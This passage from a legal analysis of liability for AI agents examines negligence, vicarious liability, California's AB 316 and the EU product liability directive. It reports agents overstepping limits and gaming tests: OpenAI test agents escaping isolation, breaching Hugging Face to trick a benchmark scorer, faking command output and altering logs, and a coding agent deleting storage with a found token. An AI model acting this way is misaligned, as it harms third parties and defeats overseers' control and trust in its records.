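His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its doctors. The license left the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and in 2023 Alabama's supreme court upheld judgment for HeartWise on negligence. HLC says the license meant that the developer owed no duty over diagnosis or the reading of scans, and suggests that such contracts may be useful defenses.

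That description is accurate but incomplete, because HeartWise was still responsible for its software despite the license. The court said that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols. The widow lost partly because she neither alleged nor had evidence of a failure in either. She also had not alleged negligent design. Her own cardiologist blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old man through a program built for people in their fifties. The court also revived her fraud claim against HeartWise over the advertising on its website.

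Similar wording would protect an agent's provider less. A doctor at the clinic did review Sampson's report, but a clause that makes the shop responsible for checking every listing is much less convincing if the provider sells the agent by promising that nobody needs to check.

### Reasonable care and industry custom

A provider that owes a duty of care is usually held to what a reasonable company would have done in its position. Courts consider industry custom but are not bound by it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* formula, still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

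There is little industry custom to judge an agent's provider against, since providers differ even on whether a person should approve the riskiest steps. Axios notes that norms about reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, which makes carelessness harder to prove. Calo nevertheless expects negligence law to push companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

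What counts as reasonable care also changes over time, and this exposes providers of hosted agents to more liability than ordinary manufacturers. A provider that learns of a fault can often correct its agent for all customers in an afternoon, whereas a heater manufacturer has to find every heater. The burden of precaution in the Hand formula is therefore small for the provider, and a delay of several weeks is difficult to defend.

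### The professional standard and *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Doctors and lawyers must show the skill of an ordinary member of their profession, and the profession's own practice largely determines what that skill is. Courts have mostly not applied this kind of professional standard to software companies. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey declined to create a tort of "computer malpractice", reasoning that technical complexity alone does not justify greater liability.

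The question has returned because AI systems now do some of the work of professionals. Epstein Becker Green think courts may eventually ask whether AI providers used a professional level of care in designing, deploying and maintaining their services. A Florida pastor, for example, alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Under a professional standard, the jury would ask whether a competent doctor would have given that advice, which the pastor could argue from the conversation and a doctor's testimony. Under the ordinary standard, he would need evidence about whether OpenAI tested and restricted its medical answers sensibly, and the company holds most of it.

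The professional standard would therefore help claimants considerably, perhaps more than a court would accept. A provider with an excellent testing program would still be liable for one incompetent answer among millions, which is close to strict liability.

The complaint in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* contains no negligence claim, although lawyers often discuss the case as one about professional liability. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. According to Nippon's account, as summarized in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), she asked ChatGPT whether the lawyer was gaslighting her, it agreed that he was, and she fired her lawyers. She then used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 court filings, which contained one invented citation.

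Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, accusing it of interfering with the settlement contract, aiding an abuse of the legal process, and practicing law without a license. The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order to stop OpenAI practicing law in Illinois. In May OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill" (RTÉ) and that users are responsible for misuse (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). The judge had not ruled on the motion by October 9, when Kalish wrote. Kalish thinks OpenAI's position is inconsistent, because the same filings praise ChatGPT as a tool that advances access to justice.

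Nippon had good reasons not to claim negligence. Its losses are legal bills, and the economic loss rule usually bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. Even a human lawyer rarely owes a duty of care to the opposing party. Dela Torre would be the more natural malpractice plaintiff, since she relied on the advice.

A finding that OpenAI practiced law without a license would not prove carelessness either. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralyzed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no license to practice medicine. New York's highest court held that the missing license was not evidence of negligence. It held him to the skill expected of people who could lawfully offer the treatment. A claimant could use that standard against a company that markets an agent as a substitute for a lawyer or doctor.

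### Acts that nobody predicted

A careless provider is liable only for the kinds of harm that made its conduct careless, and courts usually express this as a requirement that the harm be foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang explain why this requirement might not be met when a system is autonomous. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material although nobody told them to. The user and developer can say that they neither intended nor foresaw the copying. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine how the system operates instead, for example by treating its safety architecture as evidence of how much care people took.

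Their objection is stronger in some areas of law than in others. They argue that direct liability for copyright infringement requires a deliberate act of copying. Interference with a contract also requires intent, which is why Nippon and OpenAI have argued at length about whether ChatGPT can intend anything. Negligence does not require intent, and the defendant need not have foreseen how the accident would unfold, as long as the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

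*Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980) shows how far this liability can extend. A contractor had put only a flimsy barrier around a roadside excavation. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure, crashed through the barrier and hit a worker, who was splashed with scalding enamel. New York's highest court upheld the contractor's liability because a proper barrier would have guarded against the risk of a car entering the site, even though a seizure was an unlikely cause.

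Published incidents strengthen this reply. Porcaro (2026) collects several in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. In one, OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face and obtained answers to a hacking benchmark. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that a model had tried to break into its testing infrastructure for a similar reason. OpenAI described its agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, and Kalish notes that Nippon has since cited OpenAI's report on the breach to the court. Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may take an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

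Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval before any returned electrical item goes back on sale. The agent requests approval for the heater, but the request stalls. The agent then searches the shop's files and finds the manager's access token, which nobody meant it to have, in an old setup document. It uses the token to approve the listing itself.

The provider would argue, probably correctly, that no one could have predicted this sequence of events, but that should not matter much. The foreseeable risk was that an agent with broad access to files would get around an obstacle by using a credential meant for someone else. Something very similar had already happened in April 2026, when a coding agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a credential problem, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*).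 A provider sued over such an event in 2023 would have had a much better argument. Foreseeability depends on what a company knew or should have known when it acted, and the provider of a hosted agent keeps acting for as long as it runs the agent.

This reply has limits, because if a court describes the risk loosely enough ("the agent does something it shouldn't"), every harm becomes foreseeable and the requirement means nothing. If the agent had used the token to enter a supplier's building controls and switch off a fire alarm, a court could reasonably call that a different kind of harm from selling unsafe goods. The claimant also has to name a precaution that the provider carelessly omitted, such as confining the agent to the folders it needs or blocking tokens issued to other people. California now bars companies from defending themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but they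 can still dispute foreseeability.

### Harm that remains after reasonable care

A more difficult objection is that agents might still hurt people even if their provider takes every reasonable precaution. If 1,000 shops each face a 2% yearly chance of a $500,000 fire, there will be about 20 fires a year. Suppose the provider adopts every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and the number falls to five. Those five fires still do $2.5 million of damage a year. The provider was not careless, so it pays nothing, and the homeowners or their insurers bear the loss.

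Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Porcaro argues that advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully mitigate, and that the law should treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, similarly compares AI to dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners must pay for injuries even if they were careful. In October 2026, he wrote in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that current law is inadequate for rogue agents.

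The objection describes negligence correctly, but people injured by careful drivers also often recover nothing from them. Suing over the agent's design would not help with the five remaining fires either, because the same omissions would pass a risk-utility test. The strict liability rule for dynamite also fits a shop's agent poorly. Under the Restatement (Third), it covers activities not in common use that remain highly dangerous even when everyone involved is careful. Thousands of ordinary businesses may use a shop agent, and most of its mistakes do not cause fires. The rule could more plausibly cover a model capable of breaking into other companies' systems, although Calo's prediction suggests that courts will resist applying it even there.

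Other scholars see less need for a special rule. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general legal principles can already handle AI, and that laws written for one technology tend to become outdated and entrench large companies. A milder version of this view, in a Lawfare article, is that negligence and product liability need only targeted adjustments. These are good reasons to think that courts can decide cases about agents, but they do not address the complaint that some injured people will go unpaid.

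It is also unclear how much of the harm agents cause today would still happen if providers took reasonable care. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A claimant could make the ordinary argument that OpenAI's monitoring was poor.

### Getting evidence of carelessness

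The woman with the burnt kitchen may be able to use *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") even before she knows what the provider did. This doctrine sometimes lets a jury infer negligence from the accident alone. It goes back to *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say what the workers had done wrong, but barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. American courts traditionally require that the accident be of a kind that rarely happens without negligence and that the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

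The agent runs on the provider's computers, which helps show that the provider controlled it, but the shop chose some of the settings and supplied the data. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendectomy with an injured shoulder, and California's supreme court allowed an inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him. A court could treat the provider and the shop the same way, but many courts have read *Ybarra* narrowly.

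The other requirement, proving that the provider was careless, is harder to meet, and the residual-risk argument helps the provider here. If language models make mistakes even when handled carefully, one misread return note is weak evidence of carelessness. It would be stronger evidence if the agent relisted forty burnt heaters in one night and nobody intervened.

She will usually need the provider's documents, which she can demand through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Providers may resist, as OpenAI did in December 2025 when it objected to orders to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT logs. It argued that the demand was disproportionate and intruded on users' privacy, but the judge upheld the orders the following month. Her request for logs would be far smaller, covering one agent's activity around one return. Those logs would show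 what the agent did, but to show carelessness she would also want the provider's test results, reports of earlier incidents, and records of who saw the alarm.

She reaches that stage only if her complaint, which she has to write without any of this material, survives a motion to dismiss. The logs may be deleted before then. A company generally has to preserve evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, but until then it can lawfully delete its logs on a routine schedule.

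## Whether the developer, the deployer or the user answers for the agent

Complete logs would show what the agent did, but the woman whose kitchen burned would still have to connect its actions to someone she can sue. The developer, the shop and the employee who typed the request may blame one another. American law could treat the agent like an employee, whose wrongs the employer pays for, or like a tool, with people liable only for how they built, supplied or used it. Courts have so far leaned toward treating agents as tools.

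### Why software is not a legal agent

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong even if the first was not careless. Its most familiar form is *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), under which employers pay for torts that employees commit in the course of their work. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. The principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. To make an employer pay, a claimant must also show that the employer had the right to control how the employee worked and that the employee committed a tort within the scope of the job.

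If a human clerk at the shop had relisted the heater without reading the buyer's note, the shop would pay, because the clerk was careless while doing the job. The shop would probably pay even if the clerk had broken a shop rule, because a disobedient employee can still be acting within the scope of the job. It probably wouldn't pay if the clerk had taken the heater home and sold it for personal gain.

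Software does not meet the first requirement because it is not a person, which here means an individual, organization or other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. The Restatement's commentary treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way neither its designer nor its user expected. A program also owes nobody a duty of care, so it can't commit the tort that would make someone else liable.

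The claimant can still rely on vicarious liability for human employees, such as the engineer who removed a safeguard or the manager who gave the agent too much access, but she has to identify that person. If a human clerk makes a mistake, she needs to prove only that the clerk was careless. If an agent makes the same mistake, she must prove that someone was careless in building or managing it, or that it was a defective product. A shop that replaces its clerk with an agent may therefore reduce its liability for the same errors, which is hard to justify.

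Responsibility is easier to assign in contract law because nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to form a binding contract for a business even if no person reviewed the terms.

### *Moffatt* and *Mobley*

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. Air Canada refused to refund him because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible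 for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found that Air Canada itself had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, although people often cite the case as a ruling on vicarious liability. It is a Canadian small-claims decision and binds no American court. Moffatt was a paying customer, so the airline clearly owed him a duty, and nobody asked whether the chatbot's developer should share the cost.

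In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued a software supplier for discrimination instead of suing the employers that used its software to screen job applicants. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join an age discrimination claim.

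The agent in that ruling is the company, not its software. Workday can be liable directly because federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Tort law has no equivalent definition. The judge was also ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she did not decide whether the software discriminated. Her reasoning could still help claimants elsewhere. She rejected the idea that Workday was applying its customers' criteria by rote, since its software allegedly took part in the decisions. Claimants could make the same argument against a developer whose agent decides which returned heaters are safe.

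### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider whose act it is when an AI agent uses a website. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorized to use Amazon's store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to identify the assistant in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, and a similar California law. In March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues.

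During the appeal, Stockopedia reported, one judge suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Another asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. On August 4 the court lifted the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the court found that only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. The court also rejected the argument that Perplexity used the assistant to gain access. In the court's view, the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. The assistant could not be the one gaining access, because the statute applies to persons and the assistant is a tool, however advanced.

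The judges added that courts should read ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor (the rule of lenity). They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution. On September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling does not make users liable for whatever their agents do. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court expressly left tort claims open, and it was only predicting, on an early record, whether Amazon was likely to win. It also answered the narrow question of "access" by naming one person, but several people can be negligent in the same accident. Even if the shop is treated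 as having relisted the heater, the developer can still be liable for designing the agent badly. The rule of lenity would not help either of them in an ordinary negligence case.

The ruling may not cover most continuously operating agents. Comet works through a browser on the user's machine, while a hosted agent such as Gemini Spark runs on its provider's cloud. Ropes & Gray thinks the result may differ where an agent communicates directly with another company's servers. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's analysis, expects courts to examine closely how much a provider does for its users. He thinks that past some undefined point, the provider becomes the legally relevant actor.

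Users also remain exposed because, as the court noted, Amazon can still restrict them through its terms of service. A business that has to pay for its agent's conduct may struggle to recover the money from its supplier. Bristows' *Agentic AI* warns that supply contracts may give customers very little recourse.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In Perplexity's case, the court could attribute the act to a user who had asked for something, but no user asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and tried to isolate them from the internet. The agents got around the isolation, shared discoveries through an improvised message board, and entered Hugging Face's systems while looking for a way to pass the test. They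 obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI described what the agents did as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the agents' behavior from July 7 to 13 using about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope, so their findings cannot settle whether the company was careless.

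According to OpenAI, one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not know about the board. Testing resumed after repairs. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16.

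OpenAI would clearly be the company to answer for this, since it developed the models, deployed them and set their task, but it is harder to find a legal claim that fits. Strict product liability would probably fail because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its July update (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, but Greenblatt attributes only roughly 5% of the activity to it, and OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards for an internal test, not supplying it to a customer.

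A claim under the hacking statute would have difficulty meeting the intent requirement. No outside user was involved, so *Amazon v. Perplexity* would give OpenAI little help on the question of access. But the statute covers people who access a computer intentionally, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in September that hacking laws are poorly suited to covering the acts of autonomous agents.

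That leaves negligence as the most natural claim. A company that tests hacking tools creates a risk to outsiders, and it is vicariously liable for employees who carelessly overlook signs of trouble. OpenAI could reply that others contributed to the harm, since the agents used login details that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online. Hugging Face would also need to show a loss that tort law compensates, and the economic loss rule may exclude much of what it spent on investigation and repairs.

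When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw "no malicious intent", which would matter more to a prosecutor than to a court hearing a negligence claim. Others could also bring claims, because OpenAI found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to press reports cited by Zweifel-Keegan.

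### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Under this statute, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Without AB 316, a company might have argued that its agent broke the chain of causation, as an independent person's deliberate act can. A shop that leaves a ladder outside, for example, can often blame the burglar who uses it. The statute stops a company from blaming its software in the same way. It covers companies that "modified" or "used" the system, so a shop that customized its agent could not make this argument either.

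But AB 316 does not make anyone liable. The claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong, and the statute preserves other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The developer could argue that the shop removed a sensible limit, or that the heater would have caught fire even if the agent had passed on the warning. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which in practice may sound much like the autonomy defense the statute bars. A judge will have to stop lawyers from using foreseeability to revive that defense. Yao (2026) also points out in *Acting with AI* that the legislation does not specify how to divide responsibility among the people who can still be held responsible.

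### Ferguson's audit trails

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has argued that companies should not be able to avoid responsibility by blaming "rogue" agents. In *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, Bolt (2026) reports his warning that the human operators are accountable. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, Ferguson objected to describing AI tools as if they were people. According to Brinsa's paraphrase, he argued that when companies have said a system escaped human control, audit trails have later shown it doing what it was told.

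The Hugging Face records support him only in part. OpenAI told its models to break into software and chose to reduce their safeguards. It also found that training had reinforced complicated forms of cheating, which may have made the agents more likely to cheat on this test. These were all human decisions. But nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet. In its recorded reasoning, one agent even described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope". The coding agent at PocketOS had likewise broken its written rules.

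Ferguson's conclusion is sounder than his account of the facts. If companies were responsible only because their tools followed instructions, a company whose tool failed to follow them would have an excuse. The Restatement avoids this problem by treating programs as instruments whether or not they work as intended.

Audit trails can also be unreliable. Greenblatt reports that agents deliberately faked the output of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts, though every fake the investigators saw was an obvious test. The agents also altered some logs, but apparently not the original records from which the transcripts came. Someone investigating an OpenClaw agent would be less protected against tampering if the only records were files the agent can rewrite.

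Zweifel-Keegan thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need permanent logs of who authorized a task and what limits applied. That conclusion is premature because, as Brinsa notes, no rule, statute or court decision supports Ferguson's remarks. Ferguson has also opposed broad developer liability. In 2024 the FTC penalized Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, because other people could use the tool to write fake reviews. Ferguson dissented, and the agency later withdrew the order.

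### Dividing responsibility by how the task was planned

Calling an agent a tool doesn't settle how to divide blame between a person who gave a vague instruction and a company whose software filled in the details. Yao proposes looking at how the person and the agent planned the task, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of shared plans. Yao compares different ways of working with an agent to human relationships that courts already understand, without assuming that AI systems really share intentions with people.

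| How the work was divided | Legal comparison | Who mainly answers under Yao's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The person controls each step | An ordinary tool | The developer if the tool is defective or lacks warnings |
| The person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means | A client and an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
| The agent advises and the person acts | A professional relying on a consultant | The developer if the system hid its uncertainty, otherwise mostly the professional |
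| The agent pursues a goal nobody gave it | An employee who abandons the job for a "frolic" | The developer, under strict product liability |

Yao's main example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay that amount, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Because he chose the goal but not the means, Yao would place responsibility mainly on the companies that let the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. In Yao's view, Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to spend.

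A court would classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. It would check the logs to see whether a person had set a goal, whether the agent's intermediate steps led from that goal to the harm, whether the harmful step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk action without confirmation. In the heater case, relisting stock serves the shop's goal of selling returned goods, so the agent chose a bad way to pursue an authorized goal. The shop would have a good argument that the agent should have asked for confirmation before relisting an item whose buyer had reported a burning smell.

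The comparison with contractors is the weakest part of the proposal. A client usually escapes liability for a contractor's carelessness partly because the contractor is a separate business that the victim can sue. An agent is not a separate business, so the comparison offers a reason to excuse the user but no independent reason to hold the developer liable. It could also reward vague instructions. An owner who tells an agent to "deal with returns" has less control than one who reviews every listing, and might therefore be less liable.

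When an employee goes on a frolic, the employee is liable instead of the employer. The comparison has a similar gap here, because software cannot pay. Yao therefore turns to the developer and treats an agent's ability to drift without checking back as a design defect. If that ability alone were enough, almost every agent now on sale would be defective. The claimant would still have to prove that the agent is a product and, in many states, identify a reasonable alternative design.

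The Hugging Face intrusion is also a test case for the categories. Most of the agents were trying to pass the test they had been given, though many people would call them rogue. Under Yao's questions, much of the attack would count as an unauthorized means to an assigned goal, not as drift. The label makes little difference when one company is developer, deployer and user, but if a customer had ordered the test, it could determine who pays.

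Yao acknowledges that the framework is untested against court decisions, that users may approve confirmation requests out of habit, and that the company most likely to be liable often controls the logs. Yao proposes letting courts treat missing or manipulated logs as evidence against whoever controlled them. This would help the woman with the burnt kitchen more than the categories would, because she authorized nothing and does not care how the shop and its agent planned the work.

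Her case also depends on how fault is divided between the developer and the deployer, which Yao often names together. Juries already divide fault by percentage, as the one in *K.G.M.* did between Meta and YouTube. Suppose her loss is $500,000 and a jury assigns 60% to the developer and 40% to the shop, which has gone bankrupt. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, she collects $300,000. In a state with joint and several liability, she can collect all $500,000 from the developer, which then has a $200,000 claim that the shop cannot pay.

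## Which agents and companies the EU product liability directive covers

Suppose instead that the burnt kitchen is in Munich. Its owner can start with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which treats software as a product and lists the companies that must pay when a defective product causes harm. Each EU member state has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026. Only human beings can claim under it, so she can use it but the company that runs the shop cannot, though Article 5 lets her home insurer claim in her place if it has already paid her.

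### Software counts, but information does not

The 1985 directive, which the new one replaces, covered movable goods and electricity and did not mention software. The European Commission said in 1988 that programs were included, but it was answering a parliamentary question and its answer bound no court. Lawyers went on arguing, especially about software that reached the customer without a disk or a device. In recital 3 of the new directive, the legislators acknowledged that the meaning of "product" had become uncertain. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles but not to contradict them.)

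Article 4(1) lists software as a product, along with electricity, raw materials and digital manufacturing files. The article does not mention the cloud, but under recital 13 software is a product whether it sits on a device, runs over a network or reaches the customer "through a software-as-a-service model". The recital includes AI systems among its examples of software. The argument an American provider can make, that it runs the agent itself and sells only the output, is therefore very weak in the EU.

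The new directive still excludes information. Recital 13 excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books, and "the mere source code of software", which presumably means code as a text to read. The Court of Justice of the European Union drew a similar line under the 1985 directive in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). In 2016, an Austrian newspaper had printed a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatism. According to the case note *Newspaper advice that causes damage is not covered*, the column told readers to leave the poultice on for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. A reader kept it on for three hours, had a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. The court held that the inaccurate article was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and unrelated to the newspaper's properties as an object. The result matches *Winter*, the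 American case about the mushroom encyclopedia.

An agent that relists a heater on its own is a product under this distinction. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", which is how the kitchen was damaged. The directive's treatment of digital manufacturing files supports this reading. They count as products, even though they contain only information, because they make a machine such as a 3D printer work automatically.

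The harder case is again the agent that only tells the shop's owner that the heater is safe to resell. Its provider would cite *KRONE*. But a newspaper with an incorrect column is still a sound newspaper, whereas an agent sold to assess returned goods does not do what it was sold to do if it assesses them wrongly. Recital 17 also treats the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as part of the product, even though the driver may only look at the data. So a court might well hold a software provider liable for advice that a publisher could print without being liable. No court has yet had to decide this under the new rules.

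### Related services and the manufacturer's control

Article 4(3) defines a "related service" as a digital service so closely tied to a product that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Examples in recital 17 are traffic data, a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge, and a voice assistant that operates other devices. Freshfields' *Product risks today* says a digital service differs from software because it transmits data continuously or regularly. An internet connection is not a related service, because the manufacturer has no control over it.

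A related service counts as a component of the product. For example, the returns agent might check a supplier's feed of damaged goods before relisting an item. If the provider built the feed into the agent, the provider is liable when an error in the feed makes the agent defective.

The provider's liability for the feed depends on "manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5) of the directive, a manufacturer controls a component, an update or a modification if it supplies or makes it, or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control for as long as it is able to send out updates, whether or not it sends any. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others. The provider is therefore probably not responsible for a feed that the shop found and plugged in itself, but it probably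 is if it advertises that feed as part of its agent.

The provider of a hosted agent can change it at any time, so the provider controls the agent for as long as it runs. In most cases, the provider cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after launch.

### Four ways of supplying an agent

A hosted agent that a shop rents by the month is the simplest case. It is software, and recital 13 treats its developer as the manufacturer. Article 4(7) covers any supply for use in the EU in the course of business, with or without payment, so it includes free trials.

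Many agents run on another company's model, as Amazon's Seller Assistant runs on Claude. The company that builds and sells the agent is then the manufacturer of the product, and the model's developer is the manufacturer of a component. Under Article 8(1), the agent's seller is liable for defects in both, while the model's developer is liable only if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The woman can therefore claim her full loss from the seller without finding out whether the model or the code around it misread the return note. Article 12(2) lets the seller agree not to recover its costs from a small software company whose component was at fault. Such an agreement could protect a two-person firm that supplied an email connector, but the woman could still claim against that firm.

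A consultancy that built an agent is liable for its defects even if it runs the agent on its own systems and gives the shop only the results. Recital 17 excludes "services as such", but software remains a product when a company uses it to perform a service. Under Article 4(10), a company that develops a product for its own use is a manufacturer. The directive then applies from the first commercial use in the EU, which Article 4(9) calls "putting into service".

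Two older rulings by the Court of Justice help determine whether the directive covers consultancies. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish county's hospitals made their own fluid for flushing donor kidneys, and the fluid ruined a kidney. The court held that the county could be liable under the 1985 directive although it had never sold the fluid. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a heated mattress that a French hospital had bought burned a young patient during surgery. The court held that the 1985 directive did not govern the liability of a service provider that merely uses someone else's defective product. A consultancy that runs an agent it bought is in the same position as the French hospital.

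The own-use rule also covers a shop that builds an agent for itself. It could even cover an internal prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion, if the developer first used it in the EU. American product liability probably would not cover such a prototype. Even under the directive, Hugging Face could not claim, because it is a company.

Free open-source agents are usually outside the directive. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, and under recital 14 posting code in an open repository is not commercial in itself. Supply becomes commercial if the supplier charges a price, or takes personal data in exchange and uses it for anything beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability. So volunteers who publish an agent framework are not liable under the directive, but a company that builds a paid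 agent on their code is liable for flaws in that code. If the shop downloads the free agent directly and runs it, the woman may have no manufacturer to sue.

Model weights that a company gives away are harder to classify. The company may hope to sell hosted access to the same model, and free supply in the course of business is still commercial. Some of these releases also have licenses that restrict use, so they would not fit recital 14's description of open-source software.

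### Services and national fault law

The directive does not cover the work people do around the software, such as the instructions a consultant gives the agent or how the provider's staff respond to an alarm. Article 2(4) leaves claims about such work to national law on contracts and fault. Under those laws, the claimant usually has to prove carelessness without the directive's help with evidence.

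The Commission has twice proposed directives to make such claims easier. The first, a 1990 directive on liability for services, would have required service providers to prove that they were not at fault for injuries or property damage. The Commission gave it up in 1994 because it had too little support. The second, the AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have kept the requirement of fault but let courts presume, in some cases, that the fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, as Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

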